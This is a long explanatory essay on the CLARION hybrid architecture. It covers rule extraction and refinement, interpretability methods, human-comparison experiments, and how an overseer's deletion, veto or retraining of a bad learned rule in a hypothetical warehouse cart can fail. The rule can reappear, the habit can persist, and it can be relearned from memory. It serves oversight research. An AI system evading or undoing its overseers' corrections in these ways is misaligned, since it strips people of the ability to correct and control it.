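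Wilson and colleagues mention that expansion can also produce the faulty rule 2 3 → 4. The pair 2 3 occurs twice in each round, followed once by 2 and once by 4, so the rule is wrong half the time. The decisive mistake is to allow a 4 as the second of the last five positions, because those positions are 3 4 1 2 3 when the rule is wrong.

According to the slides, the program may then revise the rule, but the way it counts matches can prevent this. A negative match is counted only when the program presses 4 and fails. Suppose the network has already learned to press 2 after 3 4 1 2 3. Over ten rounds, the wider condition holds 20 times, but only the ten times the program pressed 4 are counted, and all ten were successes. The wider condition therefore scores 11/12, the same as the correct one. If pressing 4 often failed at other moments, while the network was still untrained, both conditions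 also score higher than the match-all rule, and the program can make the bad expansion.

The outcome depends on how the program combines its two levels. If the rules choose the action, the program will press 4 at the wrong moment, and the failures will lower the rule's score. After five successes and five failures, the rule scores 6/12, while the version without the extra 4 scores 6/7. The program can then shrink the rule back if the rule's gain over the match-all rule is below the threshold for shrinking.

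The result is different under the weighted sum from the sugar factory simulation, which gives the rules a weight of 0.2 and the network 0.8. If the network values pressing 2 at 0.9 and pressing 4 at 0.1, the combined scores are 0.72 and 0.28. The program then almost always presses 2, so the wrong rule rarely causes a failure and can stay in the store indefinitely. A supervisor would read the rule "after 2 3, press 4", although the system presses 2 in half of those cases.

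### Invented rules and given rules

CLARION can also form rules without the network succeeding first. In independent rule learning, it generates candidate rules, at random or in an order suited to the task, and tests them through experience.

Slusarz and Sun used this method in their sugar factory simulation. The factory's output, P, depended on the size of the workforce, W, and on the previous output, P1, through the equation P = 2W − P1, plus random noise. The program first tested ten rules of the form P = aW + b. If it deleted all ten, it tested ten more that used the previous workforce instead of the current one. If it deleted those too, it tested rules of the form P = aW + cP1. The true equation has this last form, with a = 2 and c = −1, so the program had to delete 20 wrong rules before it could test the right one.

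The program judged these rules only by reward, which was 1 if the output came within one level of the target and 0 otherwise, so an inflated Q-value could not make one of them look good. If an independent rule agrees with the network, a supervisor has two partly separate reasons to trust the action. Agreement with an extracted rule is weaker evidence, because the network chose the action that the rule records and may have helped to judge it.

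Independent rules can still be bad. Slusarz and Sun deleted a rule when its measure fell below 0.15. They give the measure as the logarithm of a fraction, which would always be negative, so the threshold presumably applied to the fraction itself. If so, a rule could fail five times out of six and still be kept.

Sun's *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures* reports that simulated learners did better on the factory task with independent rules, which do not describe the network, than with rules extracted from it. They hit the target 3.45 times in every ten trials with independent rules alone, 1.60 times with extracted rules alone and 2.77 times with both. People who had to explain their thinking as they went along hit it 2.57 times.

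A person can also write rules directly. Wilson and colleagues call these fixed rules, which can specify sequences of actions as well as single ones. Slusarz and Sun used given rules to represent instructions that some human participants had received, such as choosing the level halfway between the current output and the target. That instruction is the true equation rearranged as W = (P + P1) / 2, so the model did not have to search for the rule.

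The slides describe refinement for extracted and independent rules, but not for fixed ones. A supervisor should therefore enter a safety rule as a fixed rule. If it were entered among the extracted rules, the program could expand, shrink or delete it.

### Teaching rules to the network

In top-down learning, the network learns to behave according to the explicit rules. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a 2026 review, explains that moving knowledge in both directions gives a system the flexibility of deliberate reasoning and the efficiency of practised action. Wilson and colleagues give fixed rules a "supervisory capacity" in this process.

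The simplest method is to let the rules choose actions while the network learns from the results. Each time the braking rule stops the cart, the network updates its estimate for braking. But it gets no direct feedback on actions the cart did not perform, so it learns the value of braking without learning to avoid driving on.

An engineer could instead use the rule to set a target for every action. The slides include a suitable training method, standard backpropagation, where the error is the target minus the network's output. If the network values braking at 0.6 and driving on at 0.9, targets of 1 and 0 give errors of 0.4 and −0.9, so training raises the value of braking and lowers that of driving on. However, the outputs would then partly represent the rule's recommendation rather than only the expected reward. If the cart later returned to ordinary Q-learning, the rewards could pull the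 values away from the rule again.

This kind of teaching is slow, especially where the network is most wrong. In the slides' formula, the program multiplies the error by o(1 − o), where o is the output, before it adjusts a weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a target of 0 and an activation of 1 in the unit feeding the output, one lesson reduces the weight by about 0.008 if the network's output for driving on is 0.9, but by only about 0.001 if the output is 0.99.

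Teaching the network a rule can also change what the cart does in situations the rule does not mention, because the network uses the same weights in many states. For example, training the cart to brake for pallets can change what it does at doorways. An engineer would need to test the cart in such situations after teaching the rule.

### Other ways to extract rules

Sun calls bottom-up learning "a kind of rational reconstruction" of implicit knowledge. Other researchers have tried to describe the trained network itself. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik inserted rules that could be incomplete or wrong into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the improved rules. They wanted readable rules because it is hard to rely on a network whose decisions cannot be explained.

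TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from a trained network's outputs. It runs the network on the training examples and on extra inputs it generates, then chooses the branches that best reproduce the network's outputs.

TREPAN and CLARION would treat a faulty network differently. Suppose the cart's network brakes at every puddle, though this only wastes time. A good TREPAN tree would include the rule "puddle, therefore brake", because the network follows it. CLARION would write the rule only if braking at a puddle counted as a success. TREPAN would therefore be more useful for finding a network's faults, and CLARION for listing actions that have worked.

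TREPAN aims to extract rules that agree with the network, and fidelity measures how often they do. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose a network makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95. The rules' accuracy could be from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the five disagreements are cases the network got right. Rules with less than perfect fidelity can therefore be more accurate than the network, although they describe its decisions imperfectly.

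An auditor could measure the fidelity of CLARION's rules by running both levels on the same states and comparing each rule's action with the action that has the highest Q-value. The result would mean little without the share of states that the rules cover. In the button task, with a fully trained network, the correct rule \* 2 \* 2 3 → 4 has a fidelity of 100% but covers only one step in six. The faulty rule 2 3 → 4 covers two steps in six, with a fidelity of 50%. Sun and colleagues gave no fidelity figures in 1998, because they were comparing the model with people.

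More recent methods extract rules from networks that classify images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes one such method, NeSyFOLD. It runs all the training images through a trained convolutional network, in which small filters respond to visual patterns. For each image, it records each filter in the last convolutional layer as on or off. A rule-learning program then finds combinations of filters that predict the class of the image. For example, a raw rule might classify an image as a kitchen if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off.

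To make such rules readable, NeSyFOLD finds the images that activate each filter most strongly and compares the active regions with objects that people have outlined by hand. It then names the filter after the object that overlaps most with those regions. This can produce a rule such as "it is a bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". Even the best overlap may be poor, so "bed" could be a misleading name for whatever the filter detects. CLARION avoids this problem because its conditions refer to inputs that the designer has already named. However, a supervisor can learn something about the inside of the network from NeSyFOLD's rules but not from CLARION's.

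The number of rules matters too, because people soon lose track of a long list. A training method called Elite BackProp makes each class depend on only a few filters. According to Sawant and Krejčí, this often shrinks the rule set by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. The method trains the network to be easier to describe, so it can't help an auditor who has to examine a finished network.

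Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, spread information more widely, which makes single concepts harder to find. NeSyViT deals with this by replacing the network's final layer. Training pushes the new layer's units towards being fully on or fully off, with few on at once, and groups images of the same class together. The rule-learning program then learns its rules from these units. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. That may separate bathrooms from the other rooms in a collection of photographs, but it would also classify a picture of a forest as a bathroom.

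### Do the rules describe the computation?

The bathroom rule illustrates an objection from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Sawant and Krejčí argue that extracted rules often approximate a network's decision boundary, the line between inputs that lead to different outputs, without showing how the network arrives at its output. High fidelity does not prove that a rule matches the network's procedure, because two different procedures can give the same answers on every test case and then diverge on unfamiliar ones.

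The same problem affects some tools built for mechanistic interpretability. A transcoder is a more readable network trained to imitate one layer of a larger network. Sawant and Krejčí report the concern that a transcoder can predict the layer's output accurately while using a different mechanism from the layer's. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

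CLARION's extracted rules help to choose later actions, so a defender can argue that they do more than describe the network. When the program uses the rules to make a decision, the rule it follows is the actual reason for the action. A similar argument applies to NeSyFOLD if its users let the extracted rules classify the images, although the names of the filters remain uncertain.

This reply works only for decisions that the rules determine. When the network alone produces the decision, an extracted rule is at best an approximate description of what the network did, and the objection applies in full.

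Because CLARION's rules can act, a wrong one can send the cart down the wrong aisle, whereas a wrong branch in a TREPAN tree misleads only the person who reads it. Each bad trip also provides evidence for correcting the mistake. It lowers the network's estimate of the aisle, which was too high, and can add a negative match to the rule, until the program shrinks or deletes the rule. If the network keeps outweighing the rule, the rule does no harm, but the program gets little evidence with which to correct it.

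## The minefield and factory experiments: what the second level adds

CLARION can extract its rules from its own network, so it is not obvious that they improve its performance. Sun's group tested for a benefit by running the program with and without its top level, and by comparing it with people whose training encouraged or discouraged explicit thinking. None of these experiments tested oversight, because nobody read the program's rules to find a fault, corrected a rule or used one to stop an action. However, they provide evidence about whether a system with readable rules performs worse, and whether it should rely on such rules for everything.

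### The network with and without rules

In *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996) began with a small maze. The simulated agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. Its sensors detected only whether a wall, an opening or the goal was to its left, ahead and to its right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for hitting a wall.

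The researchers first tuned the settings of a standalone Q-learning network by trial and error, then compared it with eight versions of CLARION. In four versions, the rules alone decided 60% or 80% of the steps, as long as a rule applied. In the other four, the program added the two levels together and gave the rules a weight of 15% or 20%. Half of the eight versions refined their rules by expanding and shrinking them, and the other half left each rule as first written.

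Over 60 training episodes, the network alone averaged 15,348 moves, while the CLARION versions made about 4,600 to 6,500. Sun and his co-authors then switched off one level at a time in the trained agents, and also moved them to a larger maze. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal for the network alone and for two of the eight versions.

| Version | First maze: both levels | Network only | Rules only | Larger maze: both levels | Network only | Rules only |
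|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning network | – | 149 | – | – | 1,681 | – |
| Rules decide 80% of steps, unrefined | 11 | 36 | 13 | 492 | 1,290 | 234 |
| Rules decide 80% of steps, refined | 22 | 55 | 107 | 416 | 1,582 | 722 |

In the first maze, all eight versions did better with both levels than with either level alone, an advantage Sun's group calls synergy. Even when tested without the rules, the networks that had trained alongside them did better than the network that had trained without any. The rules had presumably led the agent through more useful moves, which gave its network better experience to learn from.

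In the larger maze, the rules carried over much better than the networks did. In all four versions with unrefined rules, the rules alone beat the complete system, so the network was making it worse. Refinement made the rules broader, but refined rules did worse on their own in the new maze than unrefined ones. The refined versions also ended up with slightly more rules for a supervisor to review.

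The maze suited rules unusually well. The sensors could give at most 27 different readings (three possibilities in each of three directions), so the six to nine rules in a typical trained agent could cover much of the task.

A harder task was a simulated minefield, where the agent steered an underwater vessel to a target using only its instruments: seven sonar readings for nearby mines, the remaining fuel, and the direction and distance of the target. Each episode had ten mines in a new random layout, so memorising a route did not help. In 500 training episodes, the network alone reached the target about 38 times, or 8%. Four versions of CLARION reached it between 254 and 302 times, or 51% to 60%. These counts include the early episodes, so they measure how fast an agent learned as well as how good it became.

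Refinement had mixed effects here too. It raised successes from 279 to 301 when the rules had a weight of 10%, but lowered them from 302 to 254 when the weight was 20%.

*Autonomous learning of sequential tasks* (Sun and Peterson, 1998) analyses how rules that come from the network can add anything to it. Slusarz and Sun summarise the answer as three factors. First, the two levels represent knowledge differently, one in discrete rules and the other in continuous values. Second, the rules change in single steps, while the network changes gradually. In the maze, for example, one good left turn at a corner can produce a rule that the agent uses on its next visit, long before the network has learned the same turn. The third factor is the test that decides which actions become rules.

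In these tasks, the readable rules improved the system's performance. This is encouraging for a supervisor, but the evidence comes from small problems and mid-1990s networks. If a network learned the minefield task well by itself, adding rules would improve its performance less.

### People in the minefield

In their 1998 study, Sun and colleagues gave people a 60-mine version of the same navigation task, which the US Naval Research Laboratory had developed. Each person sat in front of a panel of gauges and had 200 steps to reach the target. In the standard condition, people completed 100 episodes a day for five days. The tight time limit was meant to make them react to the gauges instead of working out a plan.

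The researchers could not observe the two kinds of knowledge in a person's head, so they varied the training in ways that should favour one kind or the other. In each experiment, they compared ten people with ten randomly selected runs of CLARION.

One group did a second task while steering. They heard a word about every three seconds and had to respond aloud if it belonged to that day's target category. Sun and colleagues expected this to interfere mainly with explicit thinking, and represented it in CLARION by making rules harder to learn. Both the people and the program did significantly worse than under standard training.

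A transfer experiment helps to rule out a simpler explanation of that result, that distracted people steer badly. Two groups practised in fields of 30 mines, one with the word task and one without, until they succeeded in 80% of episodes in two consecutive blocks. Both groups then moved to fields of 60 mines with no word task. The people who had practised with the distraction still did worse, even though it was gone and they had reached the same standard in practice. What they had learned seems to have carried over less well, which fits the idea that they had formed fewer explicit rules, though nobody observed those rules.

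After some episodes, other people had to step through a replay and describe what they had been thinking. One group did this on the first, third and fifth days, and another only on the fifth. The first group succeeded significantly more often over the first four days. CLARION showed a similar improvement when the researchers lowered its thresholds for learning rules and let it replay stored episodes.

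The replays make the human result harder to interpret. People who watched replays of their own episodes got extra rehearsal as well as a reason to put their thoughts into words, and Sun and colleagues included both effects in the model. A group that watched the replays in silence would have helped separate the two effects.

The learning curves of people and CLARION correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 across the standard, verbalising and second-task conditions. Any two learners who improve steadily will tend to have a high correlation, because it measures how closely their curves rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues also report that the model's scores lay within the standard error of the human scores, so the levels of success were similar as well as the shapes of the curves. They do not give the corresponding figures for the network without rules. The correlations therefore support CLARION as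 a model of how people improve with practice, but they are weak evidence that people need two levels to do it.

### The sugar factory and the simulated person

The sugar factory task gives people more time to think, but its behaviour is confusing. All quantities run from 1 to 12, and without noise, each new output is twice the workforce minus the last output. Suppose the last output was 4 and a manager sets the workforce to 5. The new output is 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. If 6 is the target and the manager sensibly leaves the workforce alone, the next output is 2 × 5 − 6 = 4, and the output keeps alternating between 6 and 4. The noise in the equation also moves the output up one level a third of the time and down one level another third.

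In 1989, Stanley and colleagues gave people this task in two versions. The second used the same equation, but the factory became a simulated person whose mood ranged from "very rude" to "loving", and the aim was to keep the mood at "very friendly". A control group received no help. A verbalising group explained their thinking after every ten trials. A third group first saw 12 examples of correct responses, and a fourth learned a rule, which was to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target.

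Slusarz and Sun ran CLARION under matching conditions. The scores are the average number of trials out of every ten that ended within one level of the target.

| Group | Factory: people | Factory: CLARION | Person: people | Person: CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Verbalising | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Halfway rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

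Every kind of explicit help raised the scores of both people and the model, but the details matched less well. With the simulated person, people did better with the rule than with the examples, while CLARION did better with the examples. The model also needed 100 practice trials before its scores for the person task counted, which Slusarz and Sun added to represent what people already know about dealing with others.

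Under the equation, someone who chose at random would be on target between 1.1 and 1.4 times in ten, so the control groups had learned something, though not much in the factory version. Someone who always followed the halfway rule, rounding where necessary, would be on target about 8.3 times in ten. People who had been told the rule were on target less than half as often as that in the factory version.

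CLARION fell just as far short, although its top level contained the correct rule from the start. The rules had a weight of only 0.2 in the weighted sum, so the network may often have outweighed the rule, but Slusarz and Sun do not report how often it did. A supervisor who found the halfway rule in the top level and assumed that the program was following it would have expected about twice as many successes as it achieved.

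### When explicit thinking hurts

Another minefield group had to verbalise much more, describing their thinking for 15 of the 25 episodes in a single session. They succeeded in only about 10% of episodes, compared with 33% for people who had verbalised in moderation. One member succeeded 60% of the time, and without that person the group's rate was about 3%. Sun and colleagues do not say how many episodes the 33% covers, so part of the gap could reflect a difference in practice. Even so, nearly everyone in the group was failing almost every episode by the end of the session.

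The researchers represented this in CLARION by lowering the thresholds for learning rules even further. They report that the program also did worse, but don't give its success rate. A very low threshold lets the program learn bad rules. At −0.3, for example, it would write a rule even for an action that turned out 0.2 worse than the network had estimated.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had found a related effect in 1988, with another simulated person. In the easy version, the person's mood depended on what the participant had just done. In the hard version, it depended on the participant's action one step earlier. Two groups of 12 participants worked on each version, and every group completed three sets of 20 trials. After the first set, the researchers told one group in each version to search for the rule behind the person's behaviour.

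In the second set, searchers given this instruction scored significantly higher than the control group in the easy version, where the relation was easy to see, and significantly lower in the hard one. Before the third set, the researchers told the searchers which of their inputs mattered, and searchers in both versions then did better than their controls. Explicit thinking was harmful only while people were looking for the rule in the wrong place.

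Slusarz and Sun simulated the search by making CLARION discard weak rules sooner and by weighting the rules and the network equally, at 0.5 each, instead of 0.2 for the rules and 0.8 for the network. The simulation reproduced the pattern, but the differences in the second set were slight, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the human experiment.

The order in which the program tests rules may explain the harm. The first ten rules include the correct one for the easy version, but all ten are wrong for the hard version. Until the program deletes them, the new, equal weights give them far more influence over its actions. Under the old weights, the network could override a rule if another action's Q-value exceeded that of the rule's action by more than 0.25. With equal weights, the difference would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because Q-values lie between 0 and 1.

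An engineer who raises the rules' weight to make a safety rule dependable therefore gives the same weight to any wrong rule in the store. It would be safer to give that much weight only to rules that someone has checked, and less to newly learned rules.

The air traffic control study that Brooks and colleagues simulated fits this account. The participants whose scores suffered under the hard target had practised the keystrokes but not the rules of the task. The target did not harm participants in the same way if their earlier training had concentrated on the rules, although the simulation did not cover this group. As in the experiment by Berry and Broadbent, relying on explicit knowledge seems to have harmed performance mainly when people did not yet have the right knowledge.

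Someone overseeing an AI system might ask it to justify every action with a rule. If the system must then act on those rules, it could perform worse, especially early in training or where the important relations are hard to spot. It could avoid some of this problem by recording explanations without using them to choose actions, but then the explanations might no longer be the real reasons for what it does.

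### How much the match proves

The main weakness of the comparison with people is that Sun's group changed CLARION's settings to represent each condition. To represent verbalising, they made rule learning easier in the minefield task and raised the threshold for deleting rules from 0.15 to 0.35 in the factory task. To represent the search instruction, they raised the deletion threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and changed the weights. Wilson and colleagues describe the same approach in the button-pressing task, where model runs with lower thresholds for learning rules represented people who were more aware of the repeating sequence.

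A critic can object that the modellers already knew the human results from the factory experiments and could choose parameter values that reproduced them. If a small change in a threshold improves performance and a large one damages it, the model can fit either result. Researchers also infer each level's contribution in people from their scores, so a good fit does not confirm that the thresholds correspond to anything in the mind. Sun and colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that they had no way to verify the two contributions directly.

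Slusarz and Sun reply that they set most parameters in advance from earlier work and did not vary them to match the human data. They usually changed only one or a few for each condition. They also argue that these changes follow what psychologists already believed, for example that talking about a task makes people think more explicitly. The group applied this approach to several quite different tasks, including the minefield, the factory, button pressing and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

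The factory scores give this reply some support. Slusarz and Sun used the same deletion threshold for verbalising in both versions of the task, and the model improved in both, as people did. Its gain was close to the human gain in the factory version (0.68 against 0.60) but much larger in the simulated-person version (1.58 against 0.90). So the modellers had psychological grounds for the direction in which they moved the threshold, and one value worked tolerably well for both versions.

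Other settings varied with less justification. The simulation of Berry and Broadbent's experiment used a learning rate of 0.04, compared with 0.1 for the very similar task from Stanley and colleagues, and started from a different deletion threshold. A more convincing test would fix all the values on one task and then predict the human scores on another before anyone collected them.

Other models may also explain the same behaviour. Gordon and Subramanian, in *A Cognitive Model of Learning to Navigate*, modelled people learning the Navy's navigation task, using both what participants said and what they did to guide the model's design. For the button-pressing task, Wilson and colleagues show results from an ACT-R simulation next to CLARION's. Zhang says that researchers have yet to show how robustly and flexibly CLARION can use what it has learned.

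These doubts matter much more for psychology than for engineering. An engineer can switch off either level of a machine and test the other alone, as Sun and his co-authors did in the maze, but nobody can switch off a person's implicit knowledge. Adding the network to the unrefined rules improved performance in the first maze and worsened it in the larger one. A supervisor would therefore need to repeat the test whenever the system moved to a new environment.

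## Correcting knowledge that is stored twice

The two levels of a CLARION agent often hold the same knowledge, which researchers call redundancy. Redundancy is one of five principles in the explicit-implicit interaction theory, an account of creative problem solving that Sébastien Helie and Ron Sun published in *Psychological Review* in 2010. Helie and colleagues list the other four: explicit and implicit knowledge both exist and differ, most tasks involve both at once, the mind integrates their results, and the mind can repeat the process several times.

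Learning in either direction can leave the same knowledge stored twice. A person who practises an instruction until it becomes a habit usually still remembers the instruction. Learning can also run from habit to explicit knowledge. Sun and colleagues cite Annette Karmiloff-Smith's 1986 proposal that children redescribe what they can already do in a more abstract and accessible form. CLARION does something similar when it writes a rule about a successful action. This doesn't change the network's weights, so the agent now has two copies of the knowledge.

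### What the second copy is for

One of the theory's test cases is a puzzle in which a man asks a bartender for water, the bartender aims a shotgun at him, and the man thanks him and leaves. The solution is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them. In the simulation by Helie and colleagues, the top-level rules contain the links between concepts that people who fail to solve the puzzle tend to make. The modellers then train the network on examples of these rules, so both levels start with the same ordinary associations.

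The program activates the network at random, and the activation spreads to concepts with similar features. The result activates a chunk in the top level. The program then uses the rules to infer what follows from that chunk and picks a response by lottery. The rules alone would keep producing the usual links between bars, guns and threats. The network stores those links more loosely, so random activation can lead to an unlikely idea, which the program can then develop using the rules.

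*Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps* describes two other uses of the theory, both about incubation, the benefit of setting a problem aside for a while. In word-recall tasks, the theory explains this benefit as the result of unconscious work that reaches distant memories. *Knowledge integration in creative problem solving* applies the theory to insight and to overshadowing, in which putting thoughts into words makes a solution harder to find.

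In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *New Psychology Theory Enables Computers To Mimic Human Creativity*, Sun also suggests that the model could become the basis for AI programs that solve problems creatively. Storing knowledge twice would help such a program find an answer by a second route, but it would also help the program find an answer that someone had tried to remove.

Deleting a rule from the subsystem that holds general knowledge may have no effect. A chunk there keeps the higher of the strengths it gets from the rules and from the network, so the rule makes no difference if the network's strength is higher.

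The program can also rebuild a deleted conclusion from other knowledge. Helie and colleagues use the example of a dog called Fido. Suppose Fido loses a leg and an engineer deletes the rule that Fido has four. Fido still has all the features of a dog, so the rule that dogs have four legs activates the old conclusion almost fully. If the engineer adds a rule that Fido has three legs, the conclusion that he has three gets a strength of 1, compared with perhaps 0.95 for four. When the program needs a single answer, it picks one at random, with probabilities set by the Boltzmann formula. It picks three legs 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.01 but only 62% of the time at 0.1.

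### An overseer finds a bad rule

Suppose an overseer reads the warehouse cart's top level and finds the rule "IF an obstacle is nearer than two metres AND the speed is low, THEN drive on," which the program extracted after some lucky trips. In states that match the rule, the network values driving on at 0.9 and braking at 0.6. The program combines the levels as in the sugar factory simulation, with a weight of 0.2 for the rules, 0.8 for the network and a temperature of 0.01. Nobody in Sun's group reported an experiment of this kind, but the results follow from the formula.

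| What the overseer does | Score for driving on | Score for braking | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.48 | Drives on |
| Deletes the rule | 0.72 | 0.48 | Drives on |
| Deletes it and adds a rule to brake | 0.72 | 0.68 | Drives on 98% of the time |
| Deletes it and vetoes driving on | Removed | 0.48 | Brakes |
| Keeps it but retrains the network to value driving on at 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.48 | Brakes 98% of the time |

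After the deletion, the chance that the cart brakes is about one in 26 billion. The habit is still there, but the overseer no longer has readable evidence of it.

Deleting the rule does no better under stochastic selection, where one level decides each step. In the maze experiment, the rules decided their share of the steps only when a rule applied. If the cart works the same way, deleting the rule leaves those steps to the network, which also makes the cart drive on.

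The added braking rule may even lose influence over time. The 1998 version of CLARION uses probability matching to weight its two levels, so the weights shift towards the network if the feedback rewards speed.

The veto works at once, but it also preserves the habit, because the network gets no direct feedback on an action the cart never performs. If someone removes the veto, or a faulty sensor keeps it from triggering, the cart will drive on the next time the situation occurs.

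The blocked action can also distort earlier decisions. To learn the value of a move, the update that Wilson and colleagues give uses the highest Q-value in the next state, including the Q-values of actions a rule has blocked. Suppose the cart can turn into a crowded loading bay, with no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. Driving on in the bay has a Q-value of 0.9, so the network learns to value the turn at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But the veto means the cart will have to brake there, so the turn is worth only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The cart may therefore keep entering bays where it then has to stop. An engineer could prevent this by excluding blocked actions from the maximum.

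Retraining the network changes the habit but leaves the bad rule in the store, where it has few chances to fail. The rule can become dangerous again if someone later increases the weight of the top level to make the safety rules more dependable. With weights of 0.57 for the top level and 0.43 for the bottom, driving on would score 0.70 and braking 0.26.

Copies of the knowledge may also exist outside both levels. CLARION has an episodic memory, which stores recent experiences as an input, an output and a result. According to Helie and colleagues, it also stores general-knowledge rules that the program has applied, and the program can select any of these items to train the networks. Another pair of networks summarises the stored episodes, including how often the agent took each action in each state. The program can use that summary for training and for extracting new rules. Even after an overseer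 deletes the rule and retrains the network, the program could therefore relearn the habit from its own records.

### Does a deleted rule come back?

The program writes a rule when an action passes the success test and no existing rule covers the step. After the overseer deletes the rule, the cart keeps driving on, so the program keeps applying the test. Whether it writes the rule again depends on which version of the test it uses.

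Suppose the network has finished learning and the outcomes don't vary. Its estimate then equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(x, a) = r + γ × max Q(y, b)

In 1998, Sun and colleagues wrote rules with a test that discounts the next state's value. Once the estimate has settled, the left side of that test is zero:

r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) = 0

Zero does not exceed a positive threshold, so the rule stays deleted. The tutorial slides leave out the discount factor, and part of the next state's value then remains:

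r + max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) × max Q(y, b)

Suppose the cart's reward is 0.18, the best value in the next state is 0.8 and γ is 0.9. The settled estimate is then 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the undiscounted test gives (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08. With a threshold of 0.05, the program writes the rule again the next time the cart drives on. A threshold of 0.1 always prevents this at this γ once the estimate has settled, because Q-values cannot exceed 1 and the remainder therefore cannot exceed 0.1.

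The simpler test for tasks with immediate feedback, r > threshold, restores the rule at once. In such tasks the network's estimate settles at the average reward, so an action with an estimate of 0.9 earns about 0.9 each time and passes any moderate threshold.

Even the discounted test can bring the rule back when outcomes vary, as real ones do. Suppose the reward for driving on is 0.36 half the time and 0 the other half, which still averages 0.18. On the rewarded trips, the left side is 0.36 + 0.72 − 0.9 = 0.18, which passes a threshold of 0.1. The chance that the rule is still absent after five trips is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The rule is also likely to return if the overseer deletes it before the network's estimate has adjusted to the results.

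An overseer can't settle this from the literature, because the published tests differ and Wilson and colleagues describe the criterion as domain-specific in their 2012 slides. She would have to check the particular agent's code and threshold.

A deleted rule may also return in a different form. A new rule lists the exact value of every input, while the deleted one may have grown broader through expansion. If the deleted rule covered two speeds, three kinds of floor and four battery levels, it could return as up to 24 narrow rules, and a search for the old wording would find none of them.

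Vetoing the action of driving on prevents the rule from returning, because the program writes rules only about actions it has performed. A rule to brake might not prevent it, because the program in the slides checks for a rule that matches both the state and the action, and a braking rule does not match driving on.

Another option, in the 2012 version, is to leave the bad rule in place but disable it by setting its weight to zero. The rule would then add nothing to the score for driving on, but it would still match the state and the action, so the program would not write a replacement. The engineer would also have to exempt the rule from refinement, or the program might shrink or delete it.

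### Making the correction last

The feedback that taught the habit has to change first. If the cart still gets more reward for driving past obstacles than for stopping, it can relearn what the overseer removes. Suppose she has deleted the rule and lowered the network's value for driving on to 0.3, so that the combined scores are 0.24 for driving on and 0.48 for stopping. At a temperature of 0.01, the cart practically never tries driving on, so it has little chance to relearn the habit. At 0.1, it tries driving on about 8% of the time, and each time the old reward raises the estimate back towards 0.9.

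She can keep the cart safe with a veto while an engineer retrains the network in simulation, where the network can drive on and receive the corrected feedback. They then need to delete or disable the bad rule, along with any narrower rules that its deletion would reactivate, and remove the old episodes from memory. Finally, they should run the network without the rules or the veto in every kind of state that the bad rule covered. If the cart brakes only when the veto is on, the network has not learned the correction.

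A habit of this kind is easier to find in CLARION than in a system with only a network, because the overseer can spot the problem in a readable rule. It is also harder to remove, because a system with only a network would not need most of these steps.

### Two copies as a check on each other

Redundancy could also help an overseer if the program compared the two levels at every step and raised an alarm when they recommended different actions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two uses of this idea in ordinary software. The flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 run two programs on separate processors. The system disconnects if their outputs differ too much for too long, and the crew can still land by backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when two programs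 disagree. A system with only two programs cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, so it needs a safe response, which for the cart would be to stop.

An alarm of this kind misses any mistake that both copies make. N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs, relies on the assumption that such shared mistakes are very rare. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

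Knight and Leveson tested that hope with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

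Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so in about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine also failed in all of those cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. The shared faults tended to be more obscure than the unshared ones, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

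The experiment was limited to one small problem. It also counted joint failures even when the wrong answers differed, so comparing the outputs could have exposed some of them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses those critics of describing it inaccurately. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

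CLARION's levels develop much less independently than the 27 programs did. The students worked separately, whereas CLARION's network usually chooses the actions that become extracted rules and helps to judge them. Both levels also learn from the same rewards, which serve as their specification. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected their specification before the experiment. If the cart's rewards favour speed over safety, both levels can learn to drive past obstacles, and the alarm will not sound.

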